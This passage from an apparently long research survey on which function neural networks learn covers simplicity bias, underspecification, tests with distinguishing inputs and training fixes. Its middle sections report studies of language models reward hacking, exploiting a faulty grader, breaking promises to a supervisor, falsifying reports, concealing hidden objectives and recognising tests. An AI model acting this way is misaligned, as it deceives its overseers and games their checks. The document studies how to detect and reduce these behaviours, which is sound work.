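| Red cross only | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Red diamond only | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 2.33 | 0.67 | 1 |

In the last row, the red cross is already worth 2 when the second stage begins, because the agent values red. Training only has to add 1, so the value of crosses reaches only a third of what it would otherwise have been. Nothing lowers the value of diamonds. This agent would even choose a red diamond, worth 3.33, over the red cross it has learned to reach, worth 3.

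The full model uses 57 numbers for all 298 agents and predicts preferences from the training history alone. Its average error (KL divergence) is 0.151, compared with 0.368 for assuming that all outcomes are equally likely. A version that uses only the last goal has an error of 0.204, so the earlier goal matters too. A version without the order of the goals has an error of 0.153, so order makes little difference overall, although reversing it can change an agent considerably when the goals share a feature.

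By the second stage, part of an agent's preference among the goals that fit the training data comes from earlier training and not from the architecture, much as in the diagonal linear networks of Anguita and colleagues. The maze results come from one network design and one training run per agent, so the ranking of features may well differ elsewhere. I expect the effect of earlier training to be more general than the ranking.

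### How far a fine-tuned behaviour spreads

Fine-tuning a language model often involves an input that never changes, like a bit that is always +1. For instance, every training example may begin with the same system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. If the examples teach the model to mention goblins, "always mention goblins" and "mention goblins under this prompt" both fit them perfectly. The min-degree interpolant ignores inputs that never vary, so by analogy the model should mention goblins under every other prompt too.

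Sometimes it does and sometimes it does not. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two language models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, under 15 different system prompts. They taught four behaviours:

- mentioning goblins
- reasoning briefly
- endorsing users' wrong solutions
- writing code that passes the visible tests but fails hidden ones, a form of reward hacking

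This gave 120 fine-tuned models. For each one, they measured *narrowness*, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

Zhao and colleagues propose that a model has a default persona, the character it shows without a system prompt, which also influences its behaviour under every other prompt. Training under a prompt that leaves the model close to its default changes this shared persona, so the trained behaviour spreads to other prompts. To test this, they compared the model's average internal activations with and without each prompt before fine-tuning. The further a prompt moved the model from its default, the narrower the trained behaviour was, with an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. The distance can rank prompts by how much a behaviour is likely to spread, but they caution against using it to predict the amount.

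They also changed the distance. They first trained the model, under a prompt for a playful mentor, to respond to 8,000 web texts as it would without any system prompt, and then taught it to reward hack under the same prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1, so the model reward hacked about as often outside that prompt. Teaching the model about goblins without a system prompt had a similar effect on a different behaviour, endorsing wrong solutions. When they later taught it that behaviour under other prompts, the earlier training reduced narrowness from 20.7 points to 7.4.

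If a model's behaviour without a system prompt is so influential, holding it fixed should keep a new behaviour in its place. Zhao and colleagues added a penalty for any change in the model's responses without a system prompt, and trained under "You are a helpful assistant":

| Model and behaviour | Rate under the training prompt, without → with penalty | Average rate under other prompts, without → with penalty |
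|---|---|---|
| Qwen, goblins | 56.0% → 61.0% | 39.4% → 4.5% |
| Qwen, reward hacking | 69.0% → 74.2% | 69.5% → 10.7% |
| Llama, goblins | 60.1% → 64.0% | 50.5% → 6.1% |
| Llama, reward hacking | 87.9% → 86.7% | 87.1% → 24.5% |

The penalty works partly by changing which functions fit. "Always mention goblins" no longer fits, because without a system prompt the model must now behave as before. The penalty does not cover other prompts, so the model's behaviour there still depends on how it generalises. The Llama model still reward hacked about a quarter of the time under those prompts.

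In a separate experiment, Qwen learned to solve programming problems by reinforcement learning with a faulty grader, which also gave full reward to programs that defined their own test and passed it. Without the penalty, the model exploited this flaw in 42% to 55% of its responses, depending on the prompt, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade it. With the penalty, the rate was at most 0.2% under all four prompts, and accuracy under the training prompt rose from 38.0% to 44.2%, almost as much as without it.

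The cheating also disappeared under the training prompt, even though the penalty does not apply there. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the penalty made the model less likely to try the exploit at all, so reinforcement learning had fewer chances to reward it. In the fine-tuning experiments, by contrast, the examples demonstrated the behaviour directly.

### Switches during pre-training

A language model can also change which rule it follows while its architecture and training method stay the same. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested saved versions, or checkpoints, of models from different points in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Each test sets a superficial answer against the intended one:

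| What comes before the question | Question | Superficial answer | Intended answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums whose answers happen to run 1, 2, 3 | 68 − 60 | 4 | 8 |
| Equations that all have the solution 83 | −25 = −41 + a | 83 | 16 |
| Claims that are obviously true or false | Is a day on Mercury longer than its year? | False | True |
| Nothing | A bat and a ball cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1.00 more. What does the ball cost? | $0.10 | $0.05 |

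In the first three tests, the examples in the prompt play the part of training data, and both rules fit all of them.

On a longer version of the first test, with 32 sums, the model OLMo3-32B was right 81% of the time after training on 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its accuracy swung similarly on the other tests but stayed stable on ten common benchmarks. Smaller models often gave the superficial answer throughout training.

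Wen and colleagues ruled out some simple explanations for the swings. One more training step barely changed the answers, even at a high learning rate, so each checkpoint's behaviour was not a momentary fluctuation. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. They propose that general and superficial mechanisms compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent training data determines which prevails. As evidence, they continued training one checkpoint on data selected to favour one rule or the other, and its answers settled in the intended direction. This was a small experiment on a single test, and it is stronger evidence that data can control the switch than that limited capacity causes it.

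The switches also affect later training. Fine-tuning on insecure code made some checkpoints more likely to choose harmful answers to unrelated questions and others slightly less likely. Wen and colleagues also picked one checkpoint that did well on their tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did badly, at 4.9 trillion. After the same training on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and the later one 29.8%. After general training, the earlier one also scored higher, 53% against 21%, on robustness to attacks that begin the model's reply with the start of a harmful answer. Still, a checkpoint that does well on one test often does badly on another. Even for two data sets of film reviews with swapped labels, the correlation across checkpoints was only 0.43.

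### Simple for a particular learner

A fixed measure of simplicity can't explain these switches, because "continue the sequence" and "do the sum" are as complicated after 2.19 trillion tokens of training as after 2.17 trillion. It also can't explain why the same prompt confines a behaviour in one model but lets it spread in another with a different training history.

Simplicity could instead be defined relative to the learner. Marty and colleagues define a rule's description length relative to the network and its training method, and note that pre-training can shorten it. On this view, a salient cue is simple because the network needs few examples to learn it, and a goal from an earlier stage is simple because much of it is already in the weights. This definition is coherent, but it gives up the main advantage of the min-degree interpolant, which one can calculate before training anything.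 A rule's description length for a particular network has to be measured by experiment. Each point on a learning curve requires training a network from scratch, which is why Marty and colleagues kept to small networks and small images.

Pre-training doesn't necessarily make the right rule the simpler one either. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) conjectures that when human feedback contains mistakes but the model already has a good grasp of what people intend, following the intention might be a simpler fit to the feedback than reproducing every mistake. The paper cites an experiment in which a student model recovered correct answers despite its teacher's errors. If the swings that Wen and colleagues found extend to such cases, whether the same feedback corrects or misleads a model could change from one checkpoint to the next.

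## How to test which function a model has learned

No measure of simplicity reliably predicts which function a large model will learn, so finding out requires testing the trained model. Ordinary test data can't distinguish the candidate functions, because they all give the right answers on it. The test has to include *distinguishing inputs*, on which two candidate interpolants give different outputs. In the two-sensor example, the only such input is (−1, −1). Other examples are Shah and colleagues' images with swapped halves and Brown and Young's mazes with two objects.

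### From candidates to a test

The procedure has four steps:

1. Name the candidates: the intended rule, the simplest interpolant and any proxies that someone has noticed in the data.
2. Build inputs on which the candidates differ.
3. Write down what each candidate would output on each of these inputs.
4. Run the model and compare its outputs with every candidate's predictions, not only with those of the intended rule.

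Writing down each candidate function's predictions before running the test shows whether the test can distinguish the candidates. A test that records only the sign of the output cannot distinguish x1 + x2 − 1 from the rule "both sensors read +1". An unseen input may also fail to distinguish the candidates. For example, when voters 1 and 2 never both vote −1 in training, the min-degree interpolant still picks the right winner on one of the two unseen combinations of votes.

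An experiment in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) shows why the model should be compared with every candidate. They trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. The accepted training strings were properly nested, and the rejected ones had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so counting brackets and checking the nesting both fit the data. The models differed in depth, number of attention heads, weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) and random seed, and all of them classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly. The test that distinguished the two rules used 1,000 strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested.

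Some models turned out to count and others to check nesting, but a third group followed a rule that was not one of the two candidates. They accepted any string that began with an opening bracket:

| String | Kind found in training? | Equal numbers | Nested | Starts with an opening bracket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | accept | accept | accept |
| `(((` | yes | reject | reject | accept |
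| `())(` | no | accept | reject | accept |
| `)()(` | no | accept | reject | reject |

If we scored a model in this group only against the nesting rule, it would seem to have partly learned to nest, because it rejects strings like the last one. The first-symbol rule does not fit all the training data, since it wrongly accepts half of the training strings that should be rejected. The models used this rule only on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it on familiar strings but not on others.

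When there are many candidate functions, choosing each test based on earlier results saves effort. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) pick an input on which the candidates disagree, test it, drop every candidate that predicted the wrong output, and repeat until the remaining candidates agree on every permitted input. If the true function was on the original list, the remaining candidates also agree with it on all those inputs, including untested ones. Telling eight candidates apart takes at least three tests in the worst case if each test has only two possible outcomes.

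The method was tested on networks that read images of three handwritten digits, where the hue of the ink correlated with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on held-out images. After edits to a single digit, their outputs differed from labels based on shape 26% of the time, the same rate at which labels based on hue differ from labels based on shape. Determining how a network read an image took 13.6 edits on average.

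### Estimating the coefficients

When a model's inputs are bits, testing can recover the formula for the function it learned. Each coefficient in the formula is the average, over all inputs, of the model's output times a product of input bits, as in the majority vote example. A random sample of inputs is enough to estimate it.

The sample must come from the whole input space. On the three rows that occur in training, the output times x1·x2 is 1 for every interpolant, so averaging over the training data would give 1 whichever function the network had learned.

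Suppose a network has learned x1 + x2 − 1, and a tester runs it on 1,000 random inputs:

| x1 | x2 | Times drawn | Output | Output × x1·x2 | Output × x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 240 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 260 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | 245 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| −1 | −1 | 255 | −3 | −3 | +3 |

The estimated coefficient of x1·x2 is (240 + 260 + 245 − 3 × 255)/1,000 = −0.02, and its exact value is 0. The estimated coefficient of x1 is (240 − 260 + 245 + 3 × 255)/1,000 = 0.99, and its exact value is 1. If the network had learned the true product, the estimates would have been 1 for x1·x2 and −0.03 for x1. For a network between these two cases, the coefficient of x1·x2 is the leakage.

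With 1,000 inputs, the estimate for x1·x2 is typically off by about 0.05, and halving the error takes four times as many inputs. If the outputs lie between −1 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that about 2,950 random inputs put an estimate within 0.05 of the true coefficient with 95% probability. If the outputs lie between −3 and 3, it takes nine times as many. The required number of inputs doesn't depend on the number of bits, and the same sample can be used to estimate every coefficient.

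The number of coefficients doubles with every added bit, which makes it hard to estimate them all. A tester can instead estimate the few that the candidates contain and then check whether anything is missing, because the squares of all the coefficients add up to the average squared output. For x1 + x2 − 1, the sum of the squares and the average squared output are both 3. If the squares of the estimated coefficients added up to only 2, the remaining third of the total would come from products that none of the candidates contain.

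The Goldreich–Levin algorithm can find those products without trying them one by one. As *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy* (2025) explains, it can estimate the sum of the squared coefficients in a group of products from a modest number of samples. It discards groups whose sum is below a threshold and splits the rest into smaller groups. Few products can remain, because if all the squared coefficients add up to 3, for example, at most 300 coefficients can have a magnitude of 0.1 or more. The method is useful only if the function has a few large coefficients rather than many small ones.

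### Training the same model again

Another test, which doesn't need a list of candidates, is to retrain the model with a different random seed, the number that determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. If the two models agree on ordinary test data but disagree on other inputs, those other inputs are distinguishing inputs, and the training process doesn't determine how the model behaves on them.

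This became a standard concern with D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training process *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. In one of their experiments, 50 image classifiers differed only in the seed:

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
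|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ImageNet) | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Familiar objects in varied settings (ObjectNet) | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

A model's accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the corrupted ones. Models with similar accuracy can also give different answers for the same image. On ObjectNet the copies scored almost the same, but two of them disagreed on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ordinary images of the same kinds of object. Part of that increase is unsurprising, since models that are wrong on three out of four images can give different wrong answers.

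In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) found a larger effect in speech recognition. They fine-tuned a model six times on 460 hours of clean recordings. On held-out recordings from the same source, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they spread over 8.57 points, and the run with the lowest error rate on the original source had the highest. All six runs started from the same weights, so the random seed could affect only the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With dropout turned off, most of the variation between runs remained, at least in the measures of how unequally the models served different groups of speakers.

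The usual error bars do not include this variation between seeds. For Black speakers, whom the model served worst, the six runs spanned 4.68 points, while the usual 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide. More varied training data may reduce the variation. The seed mattered much less when the model was trained on 960 hours of recordings, including less clean ones, but Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

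Agreement between seeds is much weaker evidence than disagreement. The copies share an architecture, an optimiser and any earlier training, so a strong simplicity bias can lead all of them to the same wrong function. Ma and colleagues' five transformers all failed on the two sensors, so comparing them would have given no warning. Varying the architecture and training settings can reveal functions that changing the seed alone would miss. In the bracket experiment, no one-layer model learned nesting, whatever its seed, while deeper models sometimes did.

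Code-writing models show the same weakness when one samples several answers from a single model instead of retraining it. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) gave models programming tasks with incomplete descriptions and took ten programs for each. On 50% to 73% of the tasks in one collection, depending on the model, all ten programs behaved indistinguishably, so comparing them did not reveal that the description was incomplete. Comparing programs from different models reveals more disagreement. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) cites a measurement on ambiguous tasks in which two programs from the same model gave different results on 28% of inputs, and two from different models on 57%.

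### Serving the developer or pleasing the grader

In reinforcement learning, a grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developer intends, or it might learn to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intends, both functions give the same outputs. To tell which one the model has learned, a tester needs situations where the model believes the grader rewards something other than what the developer intends.

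In July 2026, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research published a way to create such situations. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They changed these beliefs by fine-tuning the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. The documents describe what the grader and other parties prefer but never how AI models respond, so that the model has no behaviour to imitate.

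Changing only the belief about the grader would not be enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts using it, it may have concluded that users like that style too. The documents therefore give the grader and a second party, such as OpenAI's leadership, opposite preferences. A second copy of the model learns the reverse. The measure is the difference between the two copies in how often they use the style, and each candidate predicts a different result:

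| What the model follows | Copy A: grader wants the style, leadership does not | Copy B: leadership wants the style, grader does not | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The grader | uses it more | uses it less | positive |
| The leadership | uses it less | uses it more | negative |
| Neither | no change | no change | about zero |

Højmark and colleagues applied this to four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 meant to improve its capabilities, with no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and every pairing of four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the model's preference for the grader's side grew between the early and late checkpoints. Its preferences changed comparatively little in pairings without the grader, so the model was not simply becoming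 more responsive to any authority in the documents.

They then replaced style with honesty. In one test, the model needs special access rights to finish a programming task. To get them, it must promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that the task requires. One copy of the model had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse.

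| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The 87% is close to how often the late checkpoint broke the promise before it learned from the documents. The copy that believed the grader rewards honesty broke it only 9% of the time, even though the same documents said that the leadership wanted the task finished. At the earlier checkpoint, both rates were well below the starting rate, perhaps because the documents made honesty more salient in general, so the difference between copies is more informative than either rate alone. A second test, in which the model can falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

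To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please one known party. On short programming tasks, the measure identified the right party every time. On three other tests, the copy trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, which they attribute to the original model's leaning and to weak training. They also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, trained by Redwood Research, that had learned to cheat on its programming tests. On one style choice, it favoured the grader by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model.

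This is good evidence that the late checkpoint's honesty depended on its beliefs about what the grader would reward. The evidence that training in general increases reward-seeking is weaker, because it comes from a single run of one family of models. The late checkpoint also mentioned the documents more often in its reasoning, almost always the parts about the grader, but Højmark and colleagues concluded that better recall of the documents could not adequately explain the trend. A result near zero would be hard to interpret, because they had to adjust the documents and training extensively before the method worked reliably.

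### What such a test can miss

A model may follow a rule that is not on the list of candidates. In the reward-seeking study, for example, OpenAI's published guidelines for its models might influence behaviour more than any of the four parties. The elimination method of Khanzadeh and colleagues can fail without warning when the model's rule is missing from the list, because the remaining candidates can agree with one another and all be wrong. When the researchers built networks that bypassed a step every candidate relied on, some of the resulting guarantees were false. Twenty more random tests exposed 69% of these false guarantees. Random tests are therefore worth adding even when only one candidate remains.

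Investigators can also search without a list. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise in which four teams investigated a model that its makers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored it, and to conceal this. Such exercises test whether investigators can find a known hidden objective, but failing to find one in a new model does not show that it has none.

Some distinguishing inputs are impossible to create safely or realistically. Researchers can't safely give an agent control of a real power grid to test its behavior, and they can't observe what a model does with unchecked work without checking that work themselves. Edited images may contain sharp edges or odd lighting that never occurred in training, and the model may be reacting to those. Shah and colleagues' swapped halves reduce this problem because each half still looks normal on its own.

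When distinguishing inputs are unavailable, a model's internal activity on familiar inputs may give a clue. Li and colleagues found attention heads that mark the places where closing brackets outnumber opening ones, and models with such heads usually checked nesting. However, disabling the heads showed that some of them worked against the rule they predicted, so heads that correlate with a rule don't necessarily implement it. Finding the correlation also required many similar models whose behaviour on distinguishing inputs was already known.

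The last difficulty is that a model may recognise the test. OpenAI uses the word *metagaming* for reasoning about oversight or feedback that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. Such reasoning can make the candidate functions predict the same output. For example, a reward-seeking model that suspects the "grader" in its prompt is a trap may side with the developer because it expects the real grader to reward that. Its output then matches the output of a model that sincerely serves the developer.

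This is why Højmark and colleagues did not rely on stating the conflicting preferences in the prompt. When they tried it, the o3 checkpoints leaned towards the grader, but the lean did not grow from the early to the late checkpoint, and its size depended on where in the prompt the preferences appeared. They attribute this mainly to metagaming, which became more common during training. The late checkpoint was also generally less responsive to instructions in the prompt, which would shrink its measured lean for an unrelated reason. The documents showed the expected trend and the prompts did not, but this is only limited support for the documents, since both methods had recovered preferences that the researchers planted on purpose.

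The documents could fail in the same way if a model detected that someone had implanted its beliefs. A scan of about 80,000 responses, followed by manual review of the most suspicious, found one in which the model raised the possibility that the information was a red herring. The scan could detect only doubts expressed in the responses.

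## How to change which function is learned

The ways to change which function a network learns differ mainly in what the developer must know beforehand. Adding examples from the unseen region requires knowing their correct answers, while building in a symmetry requires only a rule that links unseen inputs to familiar ones. Reordering the training data requires a measure of difficulty, and adjusting the simplicity bias requires some idea of whether the right function is simple. Developers can also rewrite the task with scratchpads or index hints, or penalise changes to a language model's default behaviour. Another option is to collect more data of the same kind, which can change which cue a network prefers, according to *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*.

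### Adding examples from the unseen region

In the two-sensor task, every function of the two bits that fits the training data has the form x1·x2 + c(1 − x1)(1 − x2) for some number c. When both sensors read −1, the function outputs 1 + 4c. Adding one training example with that input and its correct label, +1, forces c to be 0 and leaves only the true function, x1·x2.

With thirteen more bits, the unseen region contains 8,192 inputs, and one label determines the output for only one of them. With that label, the min-degree interpolant is also right on all the others, because any other function that fits needs a product of at least three bits. But this works only if the thirteen bits are irrelevant. If the correct output with both sensors at −1 were the value of x3, the same procedure would be wrong on half of the region.

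A rare example may also have too little effect on training. The formula x1 + x2 − 1 is off by 4 on the new example, which adds 16/24,577, or about 0.00065, to the mean squared error over the whole training set. A training run that stops once the error falls below 0.001 could therefore keep the old formula. The developer can include many copies of the example, but only after noticing that it matters, and can't label a kind of input that no one has thought of.

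This method assumes that the added examples represent the rest of the region and are labelled correctly. A failure would show up only on other inputs from the region, so the developer should keep some labelled inputs from it out of training and use them for testing.

### Searching for rare cases during training

When a simulator can generate many situations, a program can search for the informative ones. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study agents whose training almost never separates the intended goal from a proxy. They call a level, such as a particular maze, *distinguishing* if an agent that pursues the proxy perfectly can earn much less than the maximum reward there.

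Ordinary training maximises the average reward. Suppose total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and one level in 1,000 is distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.001 on average, so training that gets within 0.001 of the optimum may return that agent. *Minimax-regret training* instead minimises the agent's largest regret on any level. A loss of 0.9 on one level counts in full, however rare that level is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if an agent is within some margin of the optimum on this measure, its average reward on any mix of the permitted levels is within the same margin of the best possible.

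In practice, a second program, called the adversary, keeps choosing levels where the agent's estimated regret is high, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs to the corner and ignores the cheese, the adversary supplies more levels with the cheese elsewhere, so nobody has to identify the proxy in advance.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three maze games. They varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and tested each agent on 256 distinguishing levels.

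| Game | Intended goal | Proxy | Share of distinguishing levels that ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | reach the cheese | reach the top-left corner | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | reach the cheese | reach the dish | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | open chests | collect keys | about 10% |

In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods still worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, a rate at which ordinary training failed. The strongest method also made small edits to levels and computed the best possible reward exactly. It succeeded in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

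Few real tasks come with such an algorithm. A more practical estimate of regret is the highest reward the agent has ever earned on a level minus its recent average there. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. The distinguishing levels in that game have three chests instead of ten, so an agent rarely earns a high reward there by luck. Its highest reward on those levels therefore stays low, and the method underestimates its regret on them.

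The adversary also needs access to distinguishing levels. When training contained none, the method could still work, but only if the edits could create them.

Minimax-regret training therefore assumes that the simulator can produce the situations that matter and that the reward is correct in them. The second assumption fails in some important cases. A reward-seeking model has no regret wherever it earns the full reward, so a wider range of situations may not help if the grader makes the same mistake in all of them. Neither the training reward nor the estimated regret would necessarily reveal the failure, so the developer would need a separate test on distinguishing levels.

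### Building in a symmetry

A developer who can't label unseen inputs may still know that certain changes to an input should leave the answer unchanged. Abbe and colleagues used this idea on the sum of all fifteen products of three neighbouring bits, where the pattern (−1, −1, −1) never occurs in the first three bits during training. They added a penalty to the training objective, the average of

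(f(x) − f(π(x)))²

over random inputs x and random reorderings π of the bits. At each training step, they estimated it from 256 inputs and one reordering. Over ten runs, the transformer's mean squared error was 0.95 ± 0.13 with the penalty and 8.14 ± 0.9 without it.

The second figure is close to the min-degree interpolant's average squared error of 8. That interpolant is off by 8 on the missing pattern, which makes up one input in eight. If the remaining 0.95 also comes entirely from the missing pattern, the network is typically off by about 2.8 there.

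The penalty covers every reordering of the fifteen bits, but the true function stays the same only when the bits rotate around their circle or reverse their order. Calculated from the coefficients, the penalty is about 29.0 for the true function and 37.8 for the min-degree interpolant. It therefore favours the true function over the simplest one, even though neither has the full symmetry. However, too much weight on the penalty would pull the network away from the correct training outputs, and the developer would see the training error rise.

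A penalty for rotations alone would avoid this conflict. Every unseen input with at least one +1 can be rotated into an input from the training support, so the correct symmetry determines 4,095 of the 4,096 unseen outputs. The only exception is the output for the input made up of fifteen −1s.

Both versions need unlabelled inputs from the unseen region, because the penalty compares outputs there with outputs elsewhere. These inputs are easy to produce when they are made of bits, but harder when they are, for example, photographs of conditions that nobody has recorded.

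A wrong symmetry doesn't always raise the training error. Suppose a developer believes that reversing both sensor readings leaves the answer unchanged. This symmetry gives (−1, −1) the same output as (+1, +1), which is +1. That output is correct if the true rule is "the sensors agree" but wrong if it is "both sensors read +1". The training data fits the symmetry in either case, because (+1, −1) and (−1, +1) have the same label. A symmetry can also be true but useless. Swapping the two sensors changes neither x1·x2 nor x1 + x2 − 1, so penalizing violations of that symmetry would not favor one function over the other.

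### Building in which inputs interact

Ma and colleagues built a different kind of knowledge into a transformer by specifying which bits should interact. They used a mask, which is a table of adjustments to the attention between each pair of positions. A person designs the table's initial values for the task, and training can change them.

| Task | Standard transformer | With the mask |
|---|---|---|
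| Two sensors, accuracy on unseen inputs | 0% | 100% |
| Majority of three, accuracy on unseen inputs | 60% | 100% |
| Sum of fifteen products, accuracy on unseen inputs | 4% | 99% |
| Sum of three products, squared error on unseen inputs | 14.98 | 5.44 |

The last result is weaker than it looks, because a model that always output 0 would have an error of 4.81 on those inputs.

A random mask of the same size did not help on the two sensors or the sum of fifteen products, so the improvement came from the designed pattern, not the extra parameters. When Ma and colleagues built the pattern into the initial attention weights instead, training erased much of it, and accuracy on the unseen sensor input stayed at 0%. A mask that training couldn't change did better, but one of its five runs apparently still failed on the sensors.

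These results show that a transformer can learn the right function from the same incomplete data, but not that it can work out which function is right. For the majority vote, Ma and colleagues designed the mask to suppress interactions that the min-degree interpolant uses, so they needed to know both the right answer and the likely mistake. They call this knowledge an oracle assumption and note that such a mask is harder to specify for language. In the two-sensor example, the same mask and the same three kinds of training example would presumably still produce the product even if the true rule were "both sensors read +1". A model with the wrong mask, like one with a false symmetry, could fit the training data and fail only on unseen inputs.

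### Ordering the training data

Abbe and colleagues also used the preference for low degree to speed up training. Their *degree curriculum* starts with inputs that have few −1s. Each time the error falls below a threshold, it adds inputs with more −1s, until it includes the whole training set.

For the parity of three bits, the stages look like this:

| Most −1s allowed in training | Min-degree interpolant | Output for three −1s (correct: −1) |
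|---|---|---|
| 1 | x1 + x2 + x3 − 2 | −5 |
| 2 | x1·x2 + x1·x3 + x2·x3 − x1 − x2 − x3 + 1 | +7 |
| 3 | x1·x2·x3 | −1 |

Parity is hard to learn from random inputs because the answer doesn't correlate with any single bit or with any product of only some of the relevant bits. When −1s are rare, each relevant bit does correlate with the answer, so the network can first find those bits and then build larger products from smaller ones.

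Abbe and colleagues trained a multilayer perceptron on the parity of 16 bits and of 30 bits, with and without the curriculum, keeping the training set and settings the same. They raised the limit in steps of four for 16 bits and in steps of one for 30 bits. The curriculum reduced the number of examples needed. On 30 bits, the network learned the function with the curriculum but failed without it, even with 100,000 examples.

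The table also shows why the curriculum doesn't fix extrapolation. The output for three −1s is wrong until the last stage, when that input enters the training data. Before then, the error grows from 4 to 8. The curriculum changes the order of the examples but adds no information about inputs missing from the full training set.

The method assumes that the developer can rank inputs by difficulty and has enough easy ones. In a random set of 100,000 inputs with 30 bits, only about 16 would have five or fewer −1s. Abbe and colleagues therefore expect the method to be more efficient if the developer can request easy examples directly. If the order is unhelpful, training stalls or is no more efficient, and the developer can easily see this. The method doesn't make wrong answers outside the training support any easier to notice.

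When training stages have different goals, their order can affect more than learning speed. In the experiments described earlier, agents kept some of their earlier goals. But Brown and Young write that comparatively little is known about how a sequence of stages with different goals shapes an agent's behaviour in new situations, so reordering goals is not yet a reliable way to choose that behaviour.

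### Making the bias weaker

The remaining option is to change how strongly a network prefers simple functions. Teney and colleagues did this by learning the activation function, which is usually a ReLU. They represented it as a curve made of straight segments joining about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trains a network with the curve fixed, and an outer loop adjusts the curve to improve accuracy on validation data. Each round starts from new random weights so that the curve suits the task rather than one particular network.

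The method gained little on ordinary image classification, where a curve that started as a ReLU ended up as a smooth version of it. The learned curves helped much more when networks had to output the class of the same images as a number instead of choosing among categories. The two tasks differed only in the function to be learned.

Teney and colleagues also trained networks on two-part images like those of Shah and colleagues, where a digit and a photograph each predict the label. With ReLUs, the networks again relied only on the digit. One learned activation function shifted the networks towards using the photograph, while another kept them relying on the digit.

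However, to find the curve that favours the photograph, the outer loop needed validation images where only the photograph predicts the label. Developers often lack such labelled distinguishing inputs. The effect also faded with long training, as the networks went back to relying mainly on the digit. Choosing when to stop training requires the same kind of validation data, because accuracy on the ambiguous images doesn't show which half of the image a network uses.

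### Making the bias stronger

Other experiments found that a stronger preference for simplicity can help under distribution shift. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) fine-tuned two ResNets and a vision transformer, all pretrained on images paired with text. They strengthened the simplicity bias in the ResNets by smoothing the ReLU, and in the vision transformer by rescaling some internal weights. By their measure, a network with a stronger bias is relatively less sensitive to fine detail.

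The table gives their scores out of 100 on wildlife photographs:

| Network | Bias | Familiar conditions | Shifted conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | unchanged | 42.5 | 27.4 |
| ResNet-50 | stronger | 46.2 | 27.0 |
| ResNet-50 | stronger still | 45.0 | 28.0 |
| ResNet-101 | unchanged | 44.4 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-101 | stronger | 48.0 | 30.9 |
| ResNet-101 | stronger still | 47.5 | 27.8 |
| Vision transformer | weaker | 46.9 | 26.6 |
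| Vision transformer | unchanged | 45.8 | 24.7 |
| Vision transformer | stronger | 44.3 | 26.6 |

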